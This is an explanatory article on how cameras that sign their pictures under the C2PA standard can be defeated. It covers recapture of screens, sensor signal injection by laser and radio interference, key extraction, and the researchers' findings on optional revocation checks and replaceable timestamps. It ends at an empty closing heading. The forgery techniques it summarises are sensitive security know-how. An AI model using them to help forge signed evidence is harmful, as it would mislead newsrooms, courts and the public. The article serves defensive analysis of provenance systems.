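# Sensor injection and analog hole attacks on cameras that sign their pictures

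## How a camera signs a photograph and where a forger can step in

A signing camera is a digital camera or phone that attaches a cryptographic signature to each picture it records, using a secret key held in its own hardware. Anyone who receives the file can check the signature to learn what kind of device produced it and whether the file has changed since. The signature is meant to give the picture provenance, a record of where it came from and what people and programs have done to it. Such a record is useful to newsrooms, insurers and courts, more so now that a generated image can pass for a photograph.

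The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a project that began in 2021 and had more than 300 members by 2025. C2PA attaches a signed record called a manifest to a file, and the public sees it under the name Content Credentials. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*, a notice issued by the National Security Agency and partner agencies in January 2025, describes this record as "cryptographically signed metadata".

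Such a signature can be valid on a picture that shows something false, or a truthful picture can lose its signature on the way to the viewer. Both failures happen at identifiable points between the lens and the viewer's screen, several of them before the camera signs the picture.

### From light to picture

When someone photographs a street protest on a phone that signs its pictures, light falls on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell measures only brightness, so the maker lays a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the grid, and each cell records one colour. The sensor outputs a table of numbers that a person could not recognise as a street.

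The sensor's raw readings travel over a short electrical link to the phone's main chip. There the image signal processor, the circuit that turns them into a viewable picture, estimates the missing colours at each point from neighbouring cells, corrects the light, suppresses noise and sharpens edges. *ProvCam* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which presents a design for a tamper-resistant camera module, traces the same route for video and shows that a phone protects little of it. The sensor sits outside the main chip, the wiring between the two is open to tampering, and the image signal processor stores its frames in ordinary memory.

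Most processors also cannot tell whether image data came from the factory-fitted sensor. In 2024, Liu and colleagues knew of sensor authentication only on some Apple devices. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes industry specifications that let a sensor and a processor authenticate each other and open a protected session. The MIPI Alliance, a body that standardises connections inside mobile devices, wrote them mainly for cars.

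Software then compresses the picture into a file, usually a JPEG, and passes it on for signing. On a phone, this software runs on a full operating system, and many components can alter the picture or supply a different one before signing.

### From picture to signed file

To sign a photograph, a camera first computes a hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint of fixed length. If *m* is the file and H the hash function, then *h* = H(*m*). With SHA-256, the function that C2PA recommends, *h* is 256 bits long whatever the size of *m*. Changing a single bit of *m* produces an unrelated *h*, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

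A public-key signature uses a pair of keys. The camera keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *h*). Anyone with the matching public key can run Verify(public key, *h*, *s*), which succeeds only if the private key produced *s* for that *h*. Knowing the public key does not help anyone work out the private key.

C2PA applies these steps in layers. The manifest holds a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time, the exposure and the fact that the device created the picture. One required assertion contains the hash of the picture, a link that C2PA calls a hard binding. Another structure, the claim, lists the hashes of all the assertions, and the camera signs the claim. If someone alters a pixel, the picture no longer matches its hash. If someone alters the capture time, that assertion no longer matches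 its hash in the claim, and changing the claim to match makes the signature invalid. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification of the standard, uses as its worked example a camera that builds the manifest, signs it and embeds it in the JPEG.

A forger can generate a pair of keys in a moment, so a public key needs a certificate to tie it to a camera. The certificate is a signed statement that the key belongs to a given maker, product or device. A certificate authority signs it, a second certificate confirms the authority's own key, and so on up to an authority that the checking software already accepts. Web browsers use the same arrangement, called a certificate chain. C2PA keeps a list of acceptable authorities. The certificate also records a security level, which the authority grants after examining the product's architecture and its state when the certificate is issued (C2PA,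 2025).

A camera can protect its private key in a secure element or a trusted execution environment. A secure element is a chip that stores keys and signs with them without releasing them. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of the main processor, where hardware keeps the operating system away from the code and data inside. It can do more than a secure element, and can even run the whole camera app, but the extra code introduces more flaws. Liu and colleagues cite several past break-ins to the type that phones commonly use.

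Some devices add attestation, a hardware-backed report about the device's own identity and state that another party can check. According to C2PA's document on attestation, a well-formed signature shows only that whoever made the claim had access to the signing key. Attestation can also show which app made the request, what type of device it ran on and whether the operating system was up to date and securely configured. In implicit attestation, only an approved app on an approved device can use the key, so the signature itself identifies the app. In explicit attestation, the hardware signs a separate report containing measurements of the running software.

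Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2021) built *Vronicle*, a provenance system for video, on Google's attestation service for Android. They noted that the service covers only the moment of the check, so an attacker could compromise a phone after it passed but before recording began. Vronicle therefore requires two reports, one before and one after recording, both bound to a key that the app creates for that video and then erases. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the service still could not detect every compromise of the operating system.

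When the photographer posts the picture, the platform will often resize and recompress it, and may drop the manifest in the process. If the manifest survives, the viewer's validator, the software that checks a manifest and reports the result, checks the file against three grades. A file is well-formed if the validator can parse it, valid if the hashes and signature match and the certificate was in force, and trusted if the certificate chain ends at a listed authority. "Trusted" is a technical term here, and C2PA states that Content Credentials make no judgement about whether provenance data are "true".

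### Five claims behind one tick

Viewers mostly do not read the result that way. They see a mark of approval and conclude that the photograph is real, which rolls together five separate claims:

1. Unchanged file: nobody has altered the file since the camera signed it.
2. Genuine device: the key belongs to a real camera of the stated make.
3. Real sensor: the pixels came from that camera's sensor.
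4. Real scene: the sensor faced the scene itself and not a picture of it.
5. Right time: the camera took the picture when the manifest gives.

If the hash function and signature scheme are secure, a valid signature shows that the file has not changed since it was signed. It covers only the bytes that were hashed, and it is not evidence of what happened before signing.

A valid signature shows that somebody used a particular private key. We can conclude that a genuine camera used it only if the certificate authority certified the right key and the key has never left the hardware. Both assumptions are reasonable for a well-made product, but no validator can test them from the file.

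The claim that the picture came from a real sensor also requires the viewer to assume that the link, the image signal processor and the software all passed on what the sensor measured. Attestation helps with the software. C2PA writes that a trusted camera app can use it to "implicitly prove that an image was obtained from the sensor". That seems too strong for most phones, because the attestation report describes the software. If someone has swapped the sensor for a device that feeds in prepared data, the attested software will process those data as usual, and the report will show no problem.

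The signature is no evidence that a photograph shows a real scene. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a manifest can describe a photograph as "Digital capture sampled from real life". That description is a statement by the signer, and the signature shows only who made it, but a viewer will naturally take it as a finding.

According to C2PA's guidance for implementers, there is also "no separate proof, only the Signer's good word" for the capture time and location. Cameras can sign innocent errors too. *C2PA Investigations* (2025) shows a Leica picture whose manifest gave the wrong capture date because the photographer had not yet set the clock. The same manifest recorded a focal length of zero and a lens adapter that the photographer was fairly sure was not on the camera. An outside time-stamp can show that a file existed by a certain moment, which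 rules out a later capture but not an earlier one. A camera needs a connection to get such a time-stamp when it signs.

### Where each attack enters

Signatures usually protect an honest signer against strangers. A bank guards its website's key because a forgery would harm the bank. With a camera, the attacker may be the owner, who has physical access to the device, unlimited time and a motive to make it sign something false. Liu and colleagues build their threat model around this person. C2PA's threat model overlaps substantially with theirs but excludes attacks that depend on breaking the ordinary security of other technology, such as the computer running a validator.

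The earliest point where a forger can step in is in front of the lens. Recapture means photographing or filming a screen, projection or print so that the result looks like a picture of the scene shown. This makes the real-scene claim false, but the other claims remain true. The file is unchanged, the device is genuine, and the pixels came from its sensor. The recorded time is also right for when the shutter opened, though wrong for the event the picture seems to show.

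The next point of attack is injection, in which a forger makes the camera treat other data or signals as light from a scene, either by interfering with the sensor or by feeding false data into the link behind it. C2PA's list of hardware attacks includes the second method, in which a forger inserts data between the lens and the processor so that the camera signs fake images. Injection defeats the real-sensor claim and therefore the real-scene claim, but the certificate remains accurate.

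Two different failures can occur at the signing step, and they need different repairs. One is key misuse, in which a forger makes a device sign false content with a key that never leaves it, typically through a flaw in the software that decides what to sign. Injection also gets false content signed with a genuine key, but the forger deceives the camera before the signing step and need not tamper with that step. In key misuse, the device is still genuine, but the forger can falsify the claim that the picture came from a real sensor, or any other statement in the manifest. C2PA gives the example of a camera maker that never checks photographers' identities. If a forger slips an identity statement into the camera's signing process, the maker appears to have confirmed a name. The maker must fix the software and then work out which earlier signatures to believe.

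Key extraction, the copying of a secret signing key out of a device, is worse. It defeats the genuine-device claim, and the claims about sensor, scene and time lose their support too, because the forger may not have used a camera at all. The forger can sign any number of files on any computer, but can impersonate only the holder of the stolen key's certificate, so the damage depends on how many devices share that key. The forgeries keep passing validation until the issuer revokes the certificate and validators receive notice of the revocation. C2PA notes that if the certificate cannot be revoked, the only option may be to remove the issuing authority from the trust list, which invalidates every manifest that depends on that authority, including genuine ones.

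Transcoding, the re-encoding of a picture in another format, size or quality, happens after the camera has finished, and usually no forger is involved. It changes the file's bytes and therefore its hash, so the unchanged-file claim fails even when the picture looks the same. If the platform discards the manifest, the viewer cannot check any of the five claims. Transcoding does not give a false picture a valid signature, but it makes unsigned pictures normal, so a picture whose manifest a forger has stripped on purpose does not stand out.

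### Why people call it the analog hole

The term "analog hole" comes from copy protection. From the late 1990s, film and music companies put digital locks on the works they sold. But customers have to see the film or hear the song, and a camcorder or microphone can record that light and sound without the lock. The companies regarded this as a hole in their defences. In 2002 and 2003 the American film industry talked publicly about a law to close it, and a bill introduced in Congress in December 2005 would have required certain conversion devices to preserve the protection. The bill never got past a subcommittee. By 2009 the industry's trade association was recommending that teachers record films as they played instead of breaking the encryption on DVDs.

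For signing cameras, the analog hole is the gap left because a camera can sign any light that reaches it, including light from a displayed fake. A forger can display a fake image and photograph it with a real camera, which signs the resulting file. The studios used the term for the reverse problem, in which a genuine work escaped protection when it was shown on a screen. Image quality also matters differently here, because a slightly blurred pirate copy is still worth watching, but traces of the screen in a recaptured image may expose the forgery.

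Better protection of keys does not prevent this, because the camera is working as its maker intended. C2PA gives the example of a photograph of a high-definition television, which would be "technically valid and realistic", and classes it as an attack on human assumptions rather than a technical attack. That classification is fair because the cryptography has not failed, but an editor still cannot rely on the signature to establish whether the scene was real.

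### Four levels of forger

How far a signature can be trusted depends on who might want to fake it. Dividing forgers into four levels is enough for most purposes, though the boundaries between the levels are rough.

An ordinary user with a signing camera or phone, used as sold, can photograph a screen, set the clock wrong or take a screenshot that omits the manifest. Anyone can therefore attack the claims that the scene is real and the time is right, although a recapture good enough to fool an expert may take more than an ordinary television.

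The skilled hobbyist can modify software, take a device apart and follow published research, and has plenty of time but little money. Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues list eleven ways to compromise a phone used as a camera, and this attacker could attempt the milder ones, such as altering the app or replacing the operating system. They say the Android version of Vronicle stops five of the eleven, though their threat model assumes that the attacker cannot carry out one of those five, bypassing the attestation service. A version running wholly inside a trusted execution environment, which they could not yet deploy in 2021, would stop two more. The remaining four, which they put out of scope, are two ways of extracting keys and two attacks on the trusted execution environment itself.

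A funded organisation, such as a criminal group or a political consultancy, can hire people who find such flaws, rent a laboratory and buy many cameras to break in testing. It could realistically replace a sensor or alter data on internal wiring, as could some hobbyists. Liu and colleagues justify planning for such an attacker by arguing that similar attacks have succeeded before and that a fake video in a court case or an election could be worth the effort. They propose sealing the sensor, processor and signing key in a single package, but still assume that nobody opens the chips.

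A state or an insider at the maker may be able to do that, but may not need to. Someone who works where the factory installs the keys, or who can compel a certificate authority, can obtain a valid certificate for a camera that does not exist. ProvCam assumes that the maker is honest, as does, in some form, every scheme in which the maker installs the keys. The claim that a genuine camera signed the picture depends on law, audits and reputation when the forger has this kind of access.

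The levels describe what it takes to find an attack, but repeating one can be far easier. Once a hobbyist has published an extracted key, an ordinary user with a laptop can sign with it, so ranking forgers by skill offers little reassurance.

### What the evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence about these attacks support different conclusions. Analysis of the standard shows what a correctly built product would accept or reject, but not whether makers build their products correctly. A laboratory test shows that an attack is possible on the equipment and under the conditions that the researchers chose. A failure found in a camera on sale shows that the attack was possible against a device that customers already owned and relied on. A maker's design document shows what the maker meant to prevent. A working prototype shows that the design can be built and at what cost, but not that it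 would survive a determined attacker. Tests of sharing show what a particular platform did to particular files on the day of the test, and platforms change their processing without notice.

None of this shows how often forgers succeed. C2PA's threat model explicitly excludes estimates of likelihood, and a count of known cases would not provide them, because it would miss forgeries that pass the validator, arouse no suspicion and are archived as genuine.

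## What analysis of the C2PA standard shows about revoked keys and timestamps

C2PA's threat model assumes that attackers do not have anyone's private signing key, though they may try to get one by breaking into a signing service, taking over a user's account there or stealing the camera. If they succeed, C2PA relies on revocation and trusted timestamps to limit the damage. Revocation is the issuer's notice that a certificate should no longer be trusted. A trusted timestamp is an outside party's signed statement that a signature existed at a given moment. In 2026, researchers found serious faults in both.

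### What C2PA sets out to protect

The threat model is part of a security document that C2PA describes as non-binding and a work in progress. In the edition for version 1.4, C2PA assumes that attackers can read every public file and manifest, use signing software as ordinary customers and publish to a large audience. It excludes attacks with quantum computers. C2PA promises that, against the attackers it does consider, a validator will detect any change to a manifest and any attempt to attach an existing manifest to a different file. It offers no protection against someone who deletes the entire manifest. C2PA also acknowledges that the specification itself may contain a mistake.

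A review on the threat-modelling blog Shostack + Friends praised C2PA for stating its assumptions, which few such documents do, but called for an explicit discussion of non-repudiation. Non-repudiation means that signers cannot later deny their own signatures. A stolen key destroys this property, because the camera's owner can claim that the thief signed any picture the owner wants to disown.

### What the researchers tested

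*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026, revised June 2026) examines version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of C2PA's product certification programme. A shorter paper for policymakers, also from April, extends the criticism to versions 2.3 and 2.4 of the specification.

Part of the study uses formal methods, which means describing a system mathematically and working out everything that could happen in it. For a security protocol, the description covers the messages each party sends and an attacker who can intercept, delete, replay and recombine them but cannot break the cryptography. The tool used is the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, according to a talk announcement, UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). Such a tool searches for all the essentially different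 ways the protocol could run. Any run that breaks a security goal is an attack. If there are none, the goal holds for the protocol as described, though a camera's software may still contain bugs that the description leaves out.

The researchers asked whether agreement holds, meaning that a validator accepts a claim with assertions *A* and timestamp *t* only if a signing device made a claim with the same *A* and the same *t*. They found that it holds for *A* but not for *t*.

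Golaszewski and colleagues then judge C2PA against five goals. The first two are the only security claims they find in the specification: validators can detect tampering with the manifest and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The other three are goals they think any provenance system needs. The signing device and the validator should agree on the timestamp, validators working from the same version and trust lists should reach the same verdict, and validators should detect a change to any bit of the file. They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five.

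That verdict sounds harsher than the formal result and the talk announcement two months earlier, which credited C2PA with achieving its limited goal of making assertions tamper-evident. The difference comes from revocation. While the key stays secret, nobody can alter a manifest unnoticed. If a thief has the key and validators do not check for revocation, the thief can rewrite any manifest and sign it again, and the two claimed goals fail along with the other three. The researchers' objection holds even though C2PA's threat model assumes secret keys, because the same model lists key theft among the attacks and revocation exists only to deal with keys that are no longer secret. The objection concerns stolen keys and does not mean that strangers can alter signed photographs at will.

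Neal Krawetz, one of the paper's eleven authors, designed SEAL, a rival method of signing media. He also runs Hacker Factor, a computer forensics business, and FotoForensics, an online service for analysing pictures, and has examined C2PA critically since 2021. Goedecke, a software commentator, writes that Krawetz seems to have "led the anti-C2PA charge". Of the other ten authors, nine work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and one works at the National Security Agency, which helped issue the 2025 government notice on Content Credentials. Krawetz's interest is a reason for caution about the paper's broader judgements, such as its advice not to rely on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. The main findings about revocation and timestamps are easier to check, since anyone can compare them with the published rules.

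### How revocation works and why validators may skip it

When a maker learns that someone has copied a key, it asks the certificate authority to revoke the certificate. The authority cannot change the copies of that certificate already embedded in pictures, so a validator has to check the certificate's current status. It could download the authority's certificate revocation list, which identifies every certificate the authority has revoked. Or it could use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to query the authority's server about a single certificate and receive a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown.

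C2PA uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether a certificate has been revoked. Under version 2.3 of the specification, dated January 2026, a camera should request the status of its own certificate just before signing and store the response in the manifest, which is called stapling. This saves the validator a query, but the response records only what the certificate authority knew on the day of signing, when the theft of a signing key may not yet have been discovered.

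If the file holds no usable information about the certificate's revocation status, an online validator "may choose" to query the server. If it does not, it issues an informational code showing that it skipped the check, and the manifest can still count as valid. Under the standard's definition, a revoked certificate prevents a manifest from being valid only if a check has found the revocation. If the issuer provides no way to query the certificate's status, the validator must treat the certificate as not revoked.

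The check is optional to protect privacy. C2PA notes that a query "can reveal to an observer the identity of the asset being validated", and an investigator who has just received a leaked photograph may not want the certificate authority to know they have it. The concern is greatest when a device uses a new certificate for every picture, because each query then concerns a single photograph.

Golaszewski and colleagues accept the concern but think C2PA chose the wrong remedy. A validator that downloads a whole revocation list does not reveal which certificate it is checking. C2PA rejects such lists because they can be large and slow to fetch, and version 2.3 forbids signing software to use them. That objection has some force for a phone on a poor connection, but much less for a newsroom, which could download the lists overnight.

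Making the check optional may not add much privacy. McCollum (2026) reviewed the study in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* during a research placement at NCC Group, a security company. She says the researchers found that web-based validators receive the entire picture, its provenance data and the user's internet address. Even a validator that ran on the user's own machine contacted a server once a minute during a session, which exposed when someone was examining a picture and for how long.

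### Why anyone can replace a timestamp

A trusted timestamp comes from a timestamp authority, a service that signs statements of the current time. The camera first makes its signature *s* and sends the authority a hash of it. The authority adds the time *t* and returns

τ = Sign(authority's private key, (H(*s*), *t*)).

A valid timestamp shows that a signature existed at a particular time. C2PA keeps a list of accepted timestamp authorities, separate from its list for signers. Version 2.3 of the standard does not require anyone to check whether a timestamp authority's certificate has been revoked.

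The weakness arises because the camera has to make the signature *s* before the timestamp τ can cover it, so *s* cannot cover τ. Anyone who has the file can replace τ with another genuine timestamp for the same signature, and the signature will still be valid. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the timestamp on a test image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

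An honest timestamp authority certifies only the present time, so a replacement timestamp can make a photograph look newer than it is, but not older. This makes the flaw more useful for discrediting a real picture than for supporting a fake one. The UMBC Cyber Defense Lab similarly describes how an adversary can use competing timestamps to cast doubt on a claim.

The flaw also weakens a defence against relabelled pictures. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites earlier work on re-signing attacks, in which someone strips the manifest from a file and attaches one with altered assertions. C2PA's guidance for implementers gives the example of a news producer who receives old footage of unrest presented as recent. The producer finds the original manifest in an archive, sees that its timestamp is earlier, and decides not to trust the newer version.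 This defence works only if the archived timestamp is the original one.

The researchers propose putting a timestamped statement inside the data that the camera signs, where nobody could replace it without breaking the signature. This inner timestamp would show that the camera signed after a certain time, and an outer timestamp would show that it signed before a later one. Apple has designed a scheme that bounds the signing time on both sides in this way.

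Even without an attacker, a picture that lacks a trusted timestamp stops validating when its certificate expires. Under version 2.3, validators check expiry against the trusted timestamp if there is one and against the current date if there is not. Golaszewski and colleagues show an image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project that validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and point out that American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. By contrast, version 2.2 contains a worked example in which a camera's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely".

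### One stolen key and three photographs

Suppose a thief copies a camera's key on 1 March and the certificate authority revokes the certificate on 1 June. An editor checks three pictures on 1 July, before the certificate expires. The owner took the first on 10 February and the second on 10 April. The thief made the third on 20 April and wrote 10 February into the manifest as the capture date. The editor wants the validator to accept the first two and reject the third.

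Without a trusted timestamp, the validator has only the date the signer wrote, and the thief can write any date. With trusted timestamps, the two genuine pictures are dated to the days the owner took them. The forgery cannot have a February timestamp, because the thief did not have the key then and an honest authority would not backdate it. The earliest timestamp it can have is 20 April.

| What the validator does | Genuine, February | Genuine, April | Forgery "from February" |
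|---|---|---|---|
| No revocation check, no timestamp | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| No revocation check, trusted timestamp | accepts | accepts | accepts, but shows 20 April |
| Revocation check, no timestamp | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Revocation check, trusted timestamp, revocation dated 1 June | accepts | accepts | accepts, but shows 20 April |
| Revocation check, trusted timestamp, revocation dated back to 1 March | accepts | rejects | rejects |

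A validator that skips the revocation check accepts all three pictures. An editor might notice that the timestamp in the second row is ten weeks later than the claimed capture date, but that proves little on its own, because a camera that was offline in February would leave the same gap.

Without timestamps, a validator can't distinguish signatures made before the theft from those made after it. Once the certificate is revoked, it rejects the thief's forgeries but also the owner's entire archive. With timestamps, the result depends on the revocation date. If the authority records the revocation as taking effect on 1 June, the validator accepts every signature timestamped before that day, including the thief's forgeries from March, April and May, and rejects later ones. If the authority backdates the revocation to 1 March, the validator rejects those forgeries but also the owner's genuine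 picture from April.

None of the five rows gives the editor the right answer on all three photographs. Better validators would not help, because the same key signed both April files in the same period, and nothing in the signatures distinguishes the owner's from the thief's. Together, the checks do confine the thief to the period between the theft and the revocation. A picture with a trusted timestamp from before the theft is safe, as long as the maker can establish when the theft took place. That may be difficult, since a thief can copy a key without removing the original.

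Timestamps can be replaced, which undermines part of this. If someone replaces the genuine February picture's timestamp with one from July, the picture appears to postdate the revocation, and a careful validator rejects it.

The table also assumes that validators follow the purpose of C2PA's rules, which the security document describes as letting revocation apply to "subsets of signatures by time-stamp". The wording of version 2.3 does not quite achieve this. When a validator queries the server for a certificate's status, the picture's timestamp must fall within the period that the server's response covers. A response fetched in July would normally cover a few days in July, so a validator that followed the rule literally would reject the genuine February photograph. It would even reject an old timestamped picture whose certificate was still good, if the file held no usable stapled response.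 C2PA cannot have intended this, but competent programmers could interpret the rule differently and build validators that give different results for the same picture.

### Validators that disagree

Validators already disagree in this way. Golaszewski and colleagues tested a generated image signed by a Nikon camera whose certificate the company had since revoked. Adobe's Inspect tool showed the signature as valid and another validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation. A Verifieddit user would have reached the right conclusion without learning why, while an Inspect user would have trusted a forgery months after Nikon revoked the certificate.

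Some of this variation is deliberate. C2PA requires a validator to support at least one version of the specification and lets it ignore parts of a manifest it does not recognise. Users may also add their own trusted authorities. The researchers' consistency goal covers only validators that share a version and trust lists, so it allows for these differences. The optional revocation check is harder to justify, because two validators with identical settings can both follow the rules and reach opposite results about the same stolen key.

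Validators can also miss changes to the file. C2PA lets a signer leave parts of the file, such as its ordinary metadata, out of the hash. The purpose is again privacy, since a photographer can then remove a location later without breaking the signature. But anyone else can insert a false location in the same place. The researchers did this with a picture from a Google phone, and the validator they used displayed the false location. They suggest handling removals with additional signatures. C2PA has not claimed to protect the excluded parts, and a validator can issue a code to show that they exist. The main fault is therefore displaying unprotected information beside protected information as if the signature covered both.

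The later version 2.3 lets a signing device declare which version of the standard it followed, which addresses one complaint, but the declaration is optional. The online revocation check also remained optional, and the timestamp still covers the signature, but the signature does not cover the timestamp. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply to the study.

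### What a conformance certificate covers

C2PA's conformance programme is meant to connect the written rules to the products people buy. For products that sign, it also sets two security levels, called assurance levels, which certificates record. Broadly, the lower level allows protection in software, while the higher one calls for the key to be in hardware and the device to prove its state by attestation before it receives a certificate. The UMBC Cyber Defense Lab noted in February 2026 that C2PA listed Google's Pixel 10 at the higher level.

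The levels would be more credible if somebody independent tested the products. Golaszewski and colleagues report that certification relies largely on what makers declare about themselves, and that nobody examines how the product functions or reads its source code. They also found that the programme defines no security requirements for validators. This is a considerable gap because the validator makes all the decisions about revoked keys and conflicting dates. Mandatory revocation checks would fix the largest flaw in the rules, but under this programme a maker could declare that its validator performed them and nobody would test whether it did. The researchers recommend independent security audits.

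### The state of the signature algorithms

Golaszewski and colleagues describe the cryptography in C2PA as battle-tested but criticize how the standard puts it together. None of these findings involves a break in the underlying mathematics. Version 2.3 allows three families of signature: ECDSA on three standard elliptic curves, RSA-PSS with keys of at least 2,048 bits, and Ed25519. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break all three.

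In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, after telling the US government about weaknesses they had found. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. The statement gives outsiders no specific reason to think that any of the three families has been broken, but they can't rule it out.

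If a signature algorithm on C2PA's list were broken, C2PA could remove it, and validators that followed the new list would reject every picture signed with it. C2PA also has a category, currently empty, for deprecated algorithms, which cameras may no longer use but validators still accept. This category would suit an algorithm that was growing weak, but it would be dangerous for one that was already broken, because a forger could sign new pictures with it and present them as old ones. C2PA uses the same list of algorithms for timestamps as for pictures, so trusted timestamps could distinguish the forgeries from genuine old pictures only if the timestamp authority had used a different algorithm.

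## Laboratory tests of false signals at the image sensor

A camera whose key is safe can still sign data that didn't come from the scene in front of it, and revoking stolen keys doesn't prevent this. An attacker might get such data into the camera by aiming light at the sensor, disturbing the sensor or its wiring with radio waves, or replacing the data on the link between the sensor and the processor.

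Most of the research concerns machine vision, such as the software that finds pedestrians for a self-driving car. Researchers count an attack as a success if a purple stripe makes the software overlook a person, even though any human viewer would notice the stripe. But a forger needs a picture that people believe, so for provenance it matters whether an experiment disturbed a picture, added something recognisable to it, or supplied a complete and believable scene.

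In the experiments, light only disturbed the pictures. Radio interference has disturbed pictures from the type of sensor used in phones and added recognisable objects to pictures from an older type. Replacing the data on the link could supply a complete scene, but the evidence for this is mostly argument.

### Light aimed at the sensor

The crudest optical attack is to dazzle the camera. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, 2021) describes shining a laser at a car's camera as a cheap and effective way to disable the car's driver assistance. The resulting picture is overexposed and would not convince anyone that a false scene was real.

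A subtler method exploits the rolling shutter, which exposes and reads a picture row by row. Many CMOS sensors have one. Most phones use CMOS sensors, which have almost entirely replaced the older CCD type in consumer devices. If a light flickers quickly while the sensor captures a picture, it brightens some rows and misses others, leaving horizontal bands.

Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues demonstrated this in *They See Me Rollin'* (2021). They used seven CMOS cameras, ranging from cheap home monitors to a surveillance camera and an iPhone 7, and, for comparison, a CCD camera that exposes the whole picture at once. For their detailed measurements, they put the camera and laser in a closed space with little or no other light.

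The attacker can choose where the bands fall but cannot draw a shape within a row, so they cannot produce a face or a line of text. Köhler and colleagues add that optical attacks need a clear line of sight and tend to look suspicious. Someone might use a laser to ruin a photographer's picture, but the damage would be obvious.

### Interference that spoils a picture

Radio waves need no line of sight. Any wire can act as an antenna, so a strong signal nearby induces small voltages in it, which the camera's circuits may process as picture data.

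In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) used this effect on eight CMOS camera systems, including two dashboard cameras, a home security camera and the first Google Pixel phone. The disruption caused purple stripes across the picture and, when stronger, frames that joined parts of two successive moments.

The stripes come from the colour mosaic on the sensor. Its rows alternate between blue-green and green-red filters, and the processor relies on that order to work out the colours. In the system that Jiang and colleagues examined most closely, interference corrupted a row on its way to the processor. The receiving circuit detected the error and discarded the row, and the next row moved up into its place. From there down, the processor treated green readings as red or blue, and red and blue readings as green. Losing another row restored the sequence and ended the stripe. If many rows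 were lost, image data from the neighbouring frame filled the gap.

The researchers ran the attacked pictures through four object detectors. Depending on the detector, 83 to 99 percent of the pictures led to at least one mistake, in which an object vanished, appeared or changed its identity. Hiding an object was easiest and changing one into another was hardest. When a detector reported a person who wasn't there, it had misread a striped picture, and a human looking at the same picture would have seen stripes. Under ideal conditions, the researchers could also cause chosen mistakes, such as hiding a particular truck, but they described this work as preliminary.

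Distance also limited the attack, whose longest measured range was a little over 30 centimetres, and only 18 millimetres on the Pixel. Owners of early Pixels and the iPhone 5 had already posted pictures with similar stripes, apparently without any attack, so purple bands in a signed photograph may come from a faulty phone.

Later work has found other kinds of disturbance. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that laid translucent red, green and blue bands over the image from one CMOS sensor, from about five centimetres away. The share of real objects that one detector found fell from 72 to 51 percent, while another detector's share barely changed. Zhang and colleagues think that the signal changed the pixel values directly, without causing rows to be lost. Earlier researchers had considered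 that difficult on CMOS sensors, and the cause is still unexplained. The attack may be a step towards finer control of the image, but so far an attacker can control only the colour and spacing of the bands.

In the most recent of these tests, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced coloured strips and noise on four CMOS sensors (*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*). The strips were no longer visible at 20 centimetres, but radio emission rules and equipment limits kept the signal fairly weak. More power would extend the range, but would not by itself turn the strips into an image of a scene.

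### Interference that adds an object

CCD sensors are much more vulnerable to false signals than CMOS sensors. A CMOS sensor measures the charge at each light-sensitive cell, but a CCD moves the charges along a shared path and measures them one after another at a single output. Interference can enter along this longer path. Because the charges reach the output in a fixed order, a signal that varies at the rate they arrive can alter individual pixels.

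Köhler and colleagues express the brightness of a pixel under attack as

*Y* = α(*C* + *M*),

where *C* is the charge from light, *M* is the charge that the interference adds and α is the camera's amplification. In their attack *M* could not be negative. They could therefore brighten a pixel but never darken it, and a pixel that was already fully bright would not change at all.

Within those limits, the researchers made a conference banner appear in the camera's output. People could recognise its text and skyline, and a Google image-recognition service read the words correctly. However, the camera was in a dark, shielded box with the transmitter three centimetres away, and the researchers could not control the banner's position or colours. In a lit scene, they injected only noise. The noise was barely noticeable to the eye, but at one camera setting it cut successful barcode readings to 1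 percent.

*GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) overcame most of these restrictions. The team tested 15 commercial CCD cameras, all in their original metal cases, and laid grey or coloured patterns over the picture in ordinary light. They could darken as well as brighten the picture and choose where the pattern appeared. When they added people and cars to 60 dark scenes, three object detectors found the additions 97 to 100 percent of the time. They also made a written notice appear on a photographed sheet of paper and the word "FAKE" appear across a picture.

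This goes well beyond disturbance, because an invented notice or an extra person in a night-time street could change what a photograph is evidence of. The injection does not replace the whole scene, though, so the forger has to work with the real background. Ren and colleagues could inject only strongly saturated colours, and could not combine a grey pattern and a coloured one in a single injection. The effect was strongest with the antenna against the camera and weakened steadily with distance.

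They also ran two forgery detectors on the results. One, which looks for the characteristic noise that a camera leaves in its pictures, missed most of the injected patterns. The other, which looks for many kinds of anomalies, worked well. The first probably did worse because the camera's own circuits had processed the false signal along with the real one, leaving some genuine traces of the camera in the injected pattern. An examiner who treats such traces as independent support for a signature could be misled, because a camera that processes a false signal can leave its traces in the picture and then sign it.

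### What carries over to signing cameras

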